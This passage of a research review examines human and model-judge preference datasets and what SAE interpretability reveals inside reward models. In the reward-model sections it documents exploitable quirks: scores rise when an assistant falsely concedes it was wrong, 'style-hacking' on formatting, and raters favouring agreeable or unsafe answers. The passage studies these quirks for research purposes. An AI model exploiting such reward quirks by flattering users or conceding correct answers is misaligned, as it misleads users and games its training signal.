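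This explanation rests on a comparison of two finished datasets, which also differ in their participants and models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built Community Alignment, tested the sampling method directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They used 60 everyday requests and two scales from research on world values. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. They drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models in the ordinary way, independently and with some randomness in the choice of words. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that stressed survival values. When they asked for four diverse responses in a single prompt, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

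Making the word choice more random did not reliably produce more varied values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that training methods were poor at moving a model towards any of these values when they used PRISM's original responses, and did much better with responses written to be diverse. A GPT-4o judge classified the responses and agreed with hand labels 80–91% of the time, so the percentages are approximate, but the gaps are too wide for that error to explain.

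People's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses curated to represent opposing values. They placed people's choices on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression, and every country had many people towards each end of both. The 21 models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of the human scores. A developer who collects choices between such answers can't learn that some users would have liked a religious one.

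However, a model told to write four responses with different values will do so even when the request has little to do with values, and annotators then have to choose between, for example, an ordinary answer about websites and an environmentalist one. Several of the strongest effects in Community Alignment seem to come from these added differences in values.

### Direct answers and formatting

Raters in most of the datasets favoured responses that answered the question. In PRISM, an informative answer of several sentences gained 44 points in win rate over a refusal or a brief acknowledgment. Practical suggestions that don't turn the request into an ethical or philosophical discussion gained 36 points in Community Alignment. Substantive, relevant answers gained 41 in Tulu 3, and concise, direct advice gained 31 on Reddit.

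Formatting had large effects too. In Chatbot Arena, responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, gained 19 points. This difference appeared in 45% of pairs, more often than any other feature in the seven datasets. In Community Alignment, responses written in prose instead of a list lost 48 points, the largest change in win rate in the study. Responses that used loose prose for a requested draft, without an outline or a letter template, lost 35. In Tulu 3, structured, instructional responses gained 27 points and responses without Markdown lost 13.

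A Community Alignment annotator who had asked about a bike tour wrote that the list format "helps me better read and understand the route planned". Lists are probably less useful for a poem. In Chatbot Arena, a feature for responses without lists or multiple options gained 6 points, and one for creative writing without lists or disclaimers gained 5. PRISM participants also slightly favoured a single high-level response over one with lists or steps (+5). Movva and colleagues call the preference for structure consistent across datasets, which is true of the large effects but not of these smaller ones.

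None of the 24 features described for HH-RLHF concerns Markdown or lists. If the dataset's paired responses rarely differ in formatting, a reward model trained only on HH-RLHF has almost no data from which to learn a preference for bullets.

### Length

Movva and colleagues hold word count constant throughout, so their figures do not measure the general preference for longer answers that Singhal and colleagues found. The figures can still show whether raters like brief or detailed responses for reasons other than word count.

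In Tulu 3, a short, minimal response lost 34 points, and 42% of the pairs differed in this way. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a brief reply without explanation lost 28 points. Some of this may still be an effect of length, because the word-count control is crude.

Short responses did better when the user had asked for brevity. Some Tulu 3 tasks call for a single-word label, and responses that added other content lost 11 points, although this feature appeared in only 3% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, with word count held constant, verbose answers gained only 2 points and terse ones lost only 1.

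The Reddit results are hard to reconcile. A "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gained 29 points, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lost 10. Concise, direct advice gained 31, but a brief reply without substance lost 12. These features presumably track different things that their short descriptions do not distinguish. Finding out whether Reddit readers like long comments would require reading the pairs. PRISM is also little help on length, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not influence the ratings.

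### Refusing requests

Four of the datasets have a feature for refusing or fulfilling requests, and their raters' preferences conflict. The table gives the change in win rate for the response that refuses, so it reverses the signs of features that describe the response that complies.

| Dataset | Kind of request | Change in win rate for refusing | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful | +34 points | 27% |
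| HH-RLHF | Violent or illegal | +14 points | 9% |
| Tulu 3 | Violates content guidelines | −10 points | 15% |
| Chatbot Arena | Any | −31 points | 16% |

The Chatbot Arena figure could have reflected annoyance at needless refusals, so Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the feature was strongest. In those pairs, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had usually produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. The published examples are all requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, such as an interview with the well-fed sole survivor of a plane crash whose companions have "mysteriously" disappeared. They show voters rewarding models for writing disturbing stories, but not how voters treat requests for dangerous instructions.

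The feature also covers more than explicit refusals. Movva and colleagues used a language model to check the data and found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the dataset, but the feature is active in 16% of pairs. At least some of the −31 points therefore comes from milder differences, such as partial or evasive answers, and some of those answers may have deserved to lose.

A separate feature, for avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions, lost 14 points in Chatbot Arena. The effect did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so it is not just a result of voters disliking refusals. Voters write the requests themselves, and someone who asks for an erotic story is unlikely to vote for a response that avoids sexual content.

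Other researchers had already found that training on Chatbot Arena data made models less safe, and these votes may explain why. Developers often combine datasets, and standard training doesn't record whose preferences a pair expresses. A reward model trained on both Chatbot Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF therefore learns from conflicting preferences about similar requests, and the result will depend partly on how many pairs each dataset contributes.

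### Uncertainty

In HH-RLHF, a response that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly lost 14 points, and 23% of pairs differed in this way. Giving advice directly gained 7 points over asking a clarifying question. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from such pairs never to express doubt, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters marked down hedging.

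However, the feature combines honest doubt with evasion, and the evidence points more towards evasion. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, the matching feature described responses that claimed confusion or lack of knowledge instead of answering. Crowdworkers would reasonably reject an assistant that claims not to understand a clear question. They did favor some kinds of questions. Asking the user "why" gained 4 points, and a feature for specific details, including targeted clarifying questions, gained 6. Avoiding a generic "tell me more" gained 4.

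In PRISM, participants disliked both evasion and definite opinions. Refusing to express an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points, expressing uncertainty instead of answering lost 10, and asserting a definite opinion lost 8. Neutral, on-topic discussion of religion gained 9, as did a formal tone free of partisan language. A developer who learned only that PRISM's raters dislike evasion might train a model to take sides, which the raters also disliked.

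Chatbot Arena's voters penalized caution more heavily. Responses full of disclaimers and hypotheticals lost 21 points, and 22% of pairs differed in this way. Definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit and 9 in PKU-SafeRLHF. But in Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the person's circumstances made almost no difference (+1). Many of its requests are for personal advice, where "it depends" may be a reasonable reply.

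### Sustainability in Community Alignment

The 34-point penalty for emphasising sustainability means that such responses won about a third of the time. The examples in Movva and colleagues' paper support their view that the advice was irrelevant to the requests. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the annotator chose a response recommending a black tuxedo over one that advised renting or buying second-hand. A beginner wanted help building a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

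The rest of the Community Alignment list supports this reading. Responses lost 25 points for offering cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details, and 10 each for focusing on luxury or on mindfulness. They gained 20 points by not emphasising community ties and 19 by not emphasising technology. The model probably followed its instruction to represent diverse values by building each response around a theme, and most of the themes had nothing to do with the request. This is more likely than the annotators disliking nature, religion, luxury, community ties and technology all at once.

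Values probably still play some part. The effect of mentioning sustainability varied significantly with annotators' politics ($p=3.3\times10^{-7}$) and with their country, which is hard to explain if everyone was just rejecting irrelevant answers. The losing response in one of the printed examples was also less clearly irrelevant. Asked what was driving the growth of remote work, it mentioned the wish to cut commuting and carbon emissions, which is at least a possible factor. Movva and colleagues report the significance of the group differences but not their size or direction, so it's unclear how much of the 34 points those differences could explain.

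### Tone, criticism and agreement

GPT-5-mini marked twelve general traits in five of the datasets. Preferences on these traits tended to split the datasets into two groups, with Reddit and Chatbot Arena in one and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment in the other. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked more than any of the other eleven traits.

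These reversals reflect differences between situations as well as between people. PRISM encouraged participants to raise subjects that mattered to them or divided their community, and few people want jokes and emojis in a reply about abortion. What counts as informal also varies, because the description given to GPT-5-mini covers both a Reddit commenter's slang and a chatbot's exclamation marks.

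A critical stance, meaning an emphasis on harms and negative consequences, raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and lowered it in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues call this trait "anti-sycophantic", but a response can dwell on the harms of fast fashion without disagreeing with anything the user said, so the result doesn't establish that Community Alignment's annotators prefer flattery. The model also brought criticism into ordinary requests, and optimistic responses that left out social critique gained 12 points. The annotators may have been rejecting irrelevant criticism, much as they rejected irrelevant sustainability advice.

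None of the 160 described features across the seven datasets is about agreeing with the user. The closest is a Reddit feature for answering without redirecting, deferring or challenging the question's premise, and it made almost no difference (+1). WIMHF would have trouble finding sycophancy even where raters reward it, because it embeds the responses without the prompts, and whether a response agrees with someone depends on what that person said.

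Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did look at the prompts, found that raters favoured the more agreeable response, though by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment. A single model graded every response, so they checked it against two others on 14,201 pairs. The main grader judged 42.1% of responses inappropriately agreeable, compared with 32.2% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded them and 30.6% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The graders agreed moderately on this (kappa of 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less on which response in a pair was more validating (0.29 to 0.41).

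All three graders found that raters favoured agreeable responses, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is less certain. Graders that flagged more inappropriate agreement also found larger gaps between preferred and rejected responses, and the main grader flagged the most. The published gaps are therefore probably too large, and the true gap for Community Alignment, published as 1.5 points, could easily be zero.

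### How much annotators disagree

A change in win rate is an average over raters who may want opposite things. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the effect of a feature varies from person to person. They gave each annotator $a$ a separate coefficient for feature $j$ and assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve:

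$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_{j,a}z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta),\qquad \beta_{j,a}\sim\mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\tau_j^2)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the average preference and $\tau_j$ is the spread around it. If $\tau_j$ is small compared with $\beta_j$, nearly everyone leans the same way. If $\tau_j$ is large, a sizeable minority leans the other way.

For writing in prose instead of lists, $\beta_j$ is −0.37 and $\tau_j$ is 0.42, so zero is 0.88 standard deviations above the average. About 19% of a normal distribution lies above that point. Movva and colleagues, using unrounded values, estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. The same calculation gives rough shares for the next four most divisive features.

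| Trait in the response | Average $\beta_j$ | Spread $\tau_j$ | Annotators who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, not a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Loose prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | about 13% |
| Spiritual or cultural reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | about 11% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| Practical suggestions, without ethical reframing | +0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |

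Formatting has the strongest average effect and also divides the annotators most. A reward model that scores responses the same way for everyone would learn from these pairs to favour lists, and nearly one annotator in five would get the format they like less. Mentions of food or outdoor activities have an average effect close to zero and a spread of only 0.07, so hardly any annotators care about them either way.

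The ranking of features by disagreement is reasonably stable. When Movva and colleagues randomly split the annotators who had made at least 200 judgments in half, the rankings from the two groups had a correlation of 0.77. However, the shares in the table depend on the assumption of a bell curve. If most annotators mildly like lists and a small group strongly dislikes them, the true share could be quite different from 18%.

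Some of the disagreement is related to demographics. The preference between prose and lists varied with age, education and gender. The strongest political difference concerned spiritual and cultural reflections ($p=1.4\times10^{-13}$). In a dataset this large, even slight differences can produce tiny $p$-values, so these results show that the groups differ but not that they differ by much.

### Model judges

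Model judges increasingly replace human raters, and reward models then learn from the judges' choices, as happened with UltraFeedback. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used WIMHF's approach to study how the judges' preferences differ from people's. They combined 27,734 English-language pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, again leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged every pair.

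Because the same judges rated all the pairs, Wedgwood and colleagues could train one SAE on the whole collection, again with 32 features and an average of four active per pair. For each of the 18 features that got reliable descriptions, they computed the change in win rate with length held constant, once using the human choices and once using each judge's.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
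|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Average agreement with the other two judges | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Chose the response shown second | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

The model judges agreed with one another much more than with people, so a developer who uses three of them as a panel may get fewer than three independent opinions.

The 70% agreement is well below an earlier result. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when ties were left out, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. In that study, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. Wedgwood and colleagues had removed the questions with clear right answers, so their pairs were probably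 closer to the hard end of that range. They don't report how often two people would agree on the same pairs, so it is unclear how much of the 30% disagreement is due to errors by the judges.

Claude tends to prefer the response shown second. Because the order was random, this adds noise unrelated to the features, and such noise usually shrinks the measured effects. Claude's real preferences may therefore be stronger than the measurements show.

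The model judges favoured refusals more than the human raters did. For a feature about fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests, the change in win rate was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for the human raters. For a milder feature about fulfilling potentially sensitive requests, it was about four points lower for Claude, while the other two judges were closer to the human raters. Claude was also the only judge to disfavour responses that express a personal stance without mentioning the limits of being an AI. Chatbot Arena's voters reward unsafe answers, so a judge that disagrees with them on such answers may be doing what a developer wants.

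All three judges also favoured responses that focus on "concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes" over ones that embrace flexibility or uncertainty, while the human raters on average preferred the flexible ones. This reversal is less likely to be noise than a four-point gap for one judge, because it appears in three models from different companies. Wedgwood and colleagues chose to discuss the features on which judges and people differed most, out of 54 possible comparisons between a judge and the human raters, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

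The feature relevant to empathy contrasts responses about personal growth and resilience with responses about emotions, empathy or spirituality. Both people and model judges preferred the second kind, but the judges' preference was at least seven points stronger. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that judges put more weight on empathy. However, a single feature measures only the difference between the two kinds of response, so the result would be the same if judges penalized talk of resilience.

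GPT-5.1 also favoured responses from OpenAI's own models, choosing them 12 percentage points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to how it judges responses to harmful requests. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active. The explanation works only if the OpenAI response was usually the one that refused, since GPT-5.1 favours responses that comply less than people do. Wedgwood and colleagues describe the feature as active "for the OpenAI response", which could be read to mean that the OpenAI response was the one that complied.

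### Legal and academic advice

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academics, using upvotes to measure human preference. On legal questions, they report that readers gave high ratings to bot comments pointing to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. Readers also preferred advice to act for oneself, and GPT-5.1 was more cautious. One feature contrasts clarifying the facts or following formal procedures with self-help measures such as surveillance equipment or lawsuits. Its change in win rate was about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for readers. A feature for detailed advice that goes beyond telling someone to call the police had a gap of the same size. On academic questions, readers reportedly preferred concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones.

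But GPT-5.1 agreed with the upvotes only about 30% of the time. If its choices were unrelated to the upvotes, its agreement on this many pairs would almost certainly fall within a point or two of 50%, and 30% is about forty standard errors below that. It picked the losing comment far more often than chance, which requires information about which one lost.

Movva and colleagues found that Reddit readers favour substantive, relevant answers and mark down brief replies with no content. A capable judge would be expected to share those preferences, which alone should push its agreement with readers above 50%. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.1's preferences really are the reverse of the readers', although upvotes are predictable enough for that to be possible. Movva and colleagues' reward model predicted Reddit choices with an AUC of 0.833, the highest of the five datasets they compared.

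A simpler explanation is that one set of choices was recorded backwards. If so, the true agreement would be about 70%, the same as GPT-5.1's on the main collection. Wedgwood and colleagues don't explain the low figure, and nothing in their paper confirms an error.

If the upvotes are reversed, the findings about GPT-5.1 stand, but the findings about readers become the opposite. Academics on Reddit would prefer longer, more formal comments, as GPT-5.1 does, and readers of the legal forum would dislike being sent to outside resources. If GPT-5.1's choices are reversed instead, the findings about readers stand, and GPT-5.1 would favour short, informal comments. That seems less likely, because other studies have often found that model judges favour length.

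Movva and colleagues' own Reddit results don't settle whether the labels are the right way round. They found gains for long, detailed explanations (+29), concise advice (+31) and informal language (+7). Their data came from many forums, with at most 1,000 pairs from each. Reading a few dozen of the legal and academic pairs alongside their recorded upvotes would quickly show whether the labels are correct.

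## What reward models respond to inside

A regression on preference labels shows which traits correlate with a response being preferred, but a reward model trained on those labels may have learned something else. Several researchers have therefore run SAEs on a trained model's activations. This lets them delete a feature and see how the output changes, which they can't do with a dataset alone.

### An early look inside a reward model

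Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an open reward model built on GPT-J (a language model with about 7 billion parameters) and trained on HH-RLHF. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. Each SAE takes as input the residual stream, a vector of about 4,000 numbers that each layer adds to and passes to the next.

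Riggs ran the reward model on almost all of the roughly 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, leaving out the longest, and kept the 2,000 with the largest gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. A feature that matters mainly when the two scores are close would probably not show up in these pairs.

### Finding the features that move the score

The obvious way to find the important features is to ablate each one and run the model again, but doing this for 32,000 features is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the residual stream at some token, $R$ the final reward, $z_i$ the activation of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction. Ablating the feature takes $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ out of $\mathbf{h}$, so the true effect and its estimate are

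$$\Delta_i=R(\mathbf{h}-z_i\mathbf{d}_i)-R(\mathbf{h}),\qquad \hat{\Delta}_i=-z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}R$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}R$ measures how sensitive the reward is to small changes in each number in $\mathbf{h}$. One backward pass computes the gradient, and a quick multiplication then gives the estimate for each feature.

The estimate assumes that the reward changes at a constant rate as the feature goes to zero. Suppose the reward falls steadily by 1.2 points as a feature's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 4, the slope there is zero, so attribution patching gives the feature no importance, although ablating it would add 1.2 points. Riggs used a four-step version, which averages the slope at four points along the way. In this example, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 are −1.2, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average,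 −0.3, by the change in activation, −4, gives the correct answer, +1.2.

Riggs ablated each of the 300 features with the largest estimated effects and recorded the actual change in reward. This takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate every feature. The check removes features that the estimate overrated, but it can't add any that the estimate missed, because Riggs never ablated those.

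Later work suggests that such misses are a risk. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the one-step estimate with the true effect in language models of up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the changed activation, which earlier corrections had ignored. To correct for this, they add a second-order term, $\tfrac12\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change to the activation and $\mathbf{H}$ holds the second derivatives of the output. A large second-order term relative to the first estimate also indicates that the estimate is unreliable. They leave SAE features, which add a non-linearity of their own, to future work.

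### What raised and lowered the score

One feature that lowered the reward was active on "I don't know". In one pair, ablating it raised the preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and didn't affect the rejected response, where the feature was inactive. The rater had chosen the response containing the phrase, so the feature moved the score in the wrong direction on this pair. The 1.23-point change is large for this model, whose average gap between preferred and rejected responses is 1.36 points on its training pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the change multiplies the preferred response's odds of winning by about 3.4.

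Riggs then wrote short prompts to test the features. On a prompt for which "I don't know" was the intended reply, that reply scored −7.19, lower than both "Paris is the capital of France" and a "yo mama" joke.

The reward model also gave lower scores to answers that repeated an earlier one word for word. Ablating the feature for repeated text removed only part of this penalty, and a further search found a second feature, active on the punctuation after the repeated text. The two decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.14, whereas two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would rarely exceed 0.05. Ablating both features together removed most of the penalty. Across five questions with four paraphrases each, the ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small one on paraphrases and none on the control answers.

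Web addresses also lowered the score, through a cluster of features that respond to parts of an address, such as the "://" after "https" or the slash after ".com". A reply with a made-up address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, and it still scored lower after the five strongest of these features were ablated.

Adding the polite exchange "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the reward model's score. Riggs found four features behind the increase, one of which was active on "No problem!" only if "Thank you" came before it. Ablating all four returned the score to that of the plain answer in only two of the variants he tried.

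The reward also rose a lot when the assistant said that the user was right and it had been wrong. This happened on questions about France, *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets, even though the original answers were correct. Ablating three features, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right", again removed only part of the gain. WIMHF found no such feature in HH-RLHF, but the SAEs on the reward model covered the whole conversation, including the user's messages.

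Some shortlisted features were active on film titles and the names of famous people, but Riggs couldn't write prompts that exploited them and suspects they track items in a list. Many other features seemed to respond to qualities a developer would want, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar.

The most important limitation of Riggs and Brinkmann's post is that ablation usually left part of the difference in reward unexplained, even after a couple of hours of trying. The SAEs on later layers were also less interpretable and reconstructed the activations worse, which is a problem because those layers are closest to the score. Riggs suggests that activations there may not be sparse combinations of features. His test prompts were shorter than 100 tokens and had at most one round of conversation, so the tricks may not work in longer prompts. He also calls the reward model "pretty bad",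 and blames inconsistent labels in HH-RLHF, the model's poor separation of preferred from rejected responses, and the small size of GPT-J, which limits how complex its features can be. A reader asked whether one could have found the same things just by reading high-scoring responses.

### Where the dislike of web addresses came from

Another reader of the post searched the HH-RLHF training pairs for two of the phrases. "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230.

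When only one of the two responses contains a web address, that response wins 17% of the time. On WIMHF's scale, this is a change in win rate of −65 points, without controlling for length. A reward model that detected only web addresses would learn to subtract $\ln(940/199)\approx1.55$ from the reward of a response containing one. The change in win rate for "I don't know" is −16 points, close to the −14 points that Movva and colleagues found in the same dataset for expressing uncertainty or deflecting.

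Judging by the counts, the reward model plausibly learned from the labels to give lower scores to responses with addresses. The counts don't show why crowdworkers rejected those responses. Many of the addresses may have been invented, or the responses may have sent people to a website instead of answering.

The reader was more interested in the 199 exceptions. If the reward model scores those pairs correctly, other features must be outweighing the one for addresses, or that feature must depend on more than the address. In that case, the short test prompts would show only that the model behaves crudely on unusual text. Riggs agreed that this probably explains the "Thank you" result, since in HH-RLHF the user says thank you and the assistant replies. Crude behavior on unusual text still matters, because a language model trained to raise its reward can produce text that is nothing like the original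 data. The penalty for drifting from its starting point is there partly to prevent this.

### Patterns left by preference training

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023; NeurIPS 2024) examines whether a language model's activations after preference training reflect the feedback it received. The paper defines a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that training causes and that improves performance on the training task.

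Their clearest test used a reward they knew exactly, the sum of ratings from −4 to +4 that people had given to individual words. They used this reward to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They then trained SAEs on the five layers that had changed most and fitted a probe, a simple regression, to predict each word's rating from the SAE features.

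The probe ranked words poorly. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was 0.093 for the best of the three models and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others. A tau of 0.093 means the probe put two words in the right order about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This correlation was statistically significant ($p=0.014$), but Marks and colleagues' description of it as high is hard to accept. The probe was better at predicting whether a word's reward was positive or negative, and got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. One of its errors was to give "precious" a score of −0.81, when the reward had been +2.7.

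Marks and colleagues trained models with DPO on HH-RLHF or on a dataset that rewards toxic replies, and had another language model write better and worse versions of each text. When the probe only had to distinguish good text from bad, its accuracy was at least 99.8%. This is weak evidence that the preference training created the pattern, because language models can generally distinguish toxic text from polite text before any such training.

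GPT-4 read descriptions of the SAE features and picked those relevant to writing positive reviews, and the researchers ablated these by setting them to zero. The average reward of the models' continuations fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The features GPT-4 picked therefore account for little of what the models had learned. Even the small falls might come from the general damage of deleting features, since the researchers compared the ablated models only with the intact ones.

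### Style and alignment features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, made the training itself work through SAE features. They froze two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and attached an SAE at layer 12 of each. A small trainable network, the adapter, reads the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at each token and outputs a mostly empty vector $\mathbf{v}$, with one number per SAE feature. A positive number amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The steered activation is roughly

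$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}}=\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{v}$$

Only the adapter is trained, so anything the model learns from the preference data has to pass through features that already have descriptions. The training data were UltraFeedback pairs rated by the reward model ArmoRM. The objective, SimPO, resembles DPO but needs no reference model. It compares the model's average log-probability per token for each response and trains the model to make the preferred response's average higher by a fixed margin.

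A language model then sorted the feature descriptions. It labelled features alignment-related if they concerned topics such as honesty, ethics, harm, flattery or refusal, and style-related if they concerned punctuation, lists, headings, code formatting, length or tone. In the 2B model, style features made up 19% of the active features before steering and about 50% of the features that the adapter used, while the share of alignment features fell from 23% to 13%. In the 9B model, the share of style features rose from 12% to 42% and that of alignment features fell from 19% to 9%.

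Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's steering of one feature category at a time to see which features mattered to the objective. They also trained new adapters that could not use style features. A lower loss means the model fits the preference data better.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full steering | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
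| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the 2B model, switching off style features raised the loss about 37 times as much per feature as switching off alignment features. For the 9B model, the ratio calculated from the loss figures is about 5.5, but the paper's appendix lists 4.83. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the model uses presentation as a proxy for quality, which they call "style-hacking".

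The evidence for this is good in the 2B model, where switching off style features undid 58% of the improvement in loss. In the 9B model it undid only 21%, and more than half of the improvement remained with both categories switched off, so the objective there relied mostly on features in neither category.

Those other features matter for the claim about quality because the "neither" category includes facts, subject knowledge and mathematics, where much of the substance of a good answer would be. Alignment features may contribute little because few of the requests call for them. Features about honesty or power-seeking, for example, are of little use in answering a request for a recipe. The experiment compares style with a particular set of moral and safety concepts, and provides less evidence about how style compares with substance.

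The language model's sorting was also rough. A person who labelled 300 of the 9B model's descriptions found 67 about style, of which the language model had identified only 23. Many style features therefore stayed on when "style" was switched off, and the true share for style in the 9B model could be well above 21%.

A bigger problem is that the steered models could hardly write. Some of the 2B model's output had no spaces between words. In a standard comparison of open-ended answers, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero. After ordinary SimPO training, the same model scored 78% in mathematics. An adapter that lowers the loss by breaking the model's prose may be relying on features that normal training would leave alone, so the findings are probably better evidence of which changes the objective permits than of how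 developers' models change.

### What deleting a feature can show

In the earlier example of baking answers, a reward model that can judge the chemistry and one that can only count bullet points could learn from the same 100 labels. A regression on those labels gives the same result whichever model a developer trains. Ablating the list feature inside each model would tell them apart, since only the model that relies on bullets would change its score. Ablation leaves the text unchanged, so the change in score has to come from the feature.

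Ablation showed that Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model gives lower scores for "I don't know", but it doesn't show whether the crowdworkers' preferences were mistaken. They may have been right to reject an assistant that dodged an easy question, so deciding whether a dependence is a flaw still requires reading the preference pairs.

Ablation can also mismeasure the size of an effect. If a reward model subtracts one point whenever at least one of two features is active, ablating only one of them when both are active does not change the score. An auditor who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. Repeated text was a milder case, with one feature for the text and another for the punctuation after it, and web addresses had at least five features.

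Ablation can also make the opposite error, overstating the importance of a feature that a model could easily have learned to do without. In Ferrao and colleagues' 9B model, switching off style features after training raised the loss by 0.75, but an adapter trained without them ended up only 0.16 worse. Some of that adapter's success may come from style features that the sorting missed. Still, the ablation measured how much the finished adapter relied on those features, not how much they were needed to fit the preference data.

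An intervention can also have a large effect just because it disrupts something the rest of the network depends on. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, so it splits exactly into contributions from 64 components, two in each of 32 layers. Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution with the change in score from swapping its activations for those from the other response in the pair. On one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points, came from the last layer, where swapping had almost no effect. Swapping a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Across six tests, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.45 to +0.13.

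Each test used a single pair, so the correlations are rough, but the mismatch makes sense. Changing the first layer changes the input to every later one, and that doesn't mean that the first layer holds the model's opinion about helpfulness. The direct contributions are no safer as a guide to causes, because other parts of the network can make up for a missing one. (They are also a different quantity from attribution patching, which tries to estimate the effect of an intervention.)

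Adding a direction to the activations can also mislead. Nadaf built directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and added them to Skywork-Reward's activations. The confidence direction raised the reward by 0.77 points per unit, and the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. The model might prefer both to a neutral statement, but it seems more likely that the directions share some other ingredient, such as whatever separates a good answer from a bad one. In that case, the experiment correctly measured each direction's effect, but the directions' names were misleading.

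### Newer reward models

GPT-J dates from 2021, and a stronger reward model might not have such crude habits. Riggs expected that a reward model for ChatGPT would not. Work from 2026 doesn't really settle this, because researchers have mostly used SAEs to build or change reward models. Sun and colleagues, for example, look for formatting features to suppress in existing reward models.

Nadaf's software can score each SAE feature by how closely its decoder direction lines up with the reward model's output weights, without running the model again. He lists this among the experiments still to do. His quick tests for known biases used at most three pairs each, too few to conclude much about either model.

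*IR$^3$* (2026) describes a similar breakdown, a "scorecard" of how much each feature adds to a response's score, for a reward function that the researchers first reconstruct. They train their SAE to be especially accurate in the direction that determines the score, which is close to an improvement Riggs had suggested.

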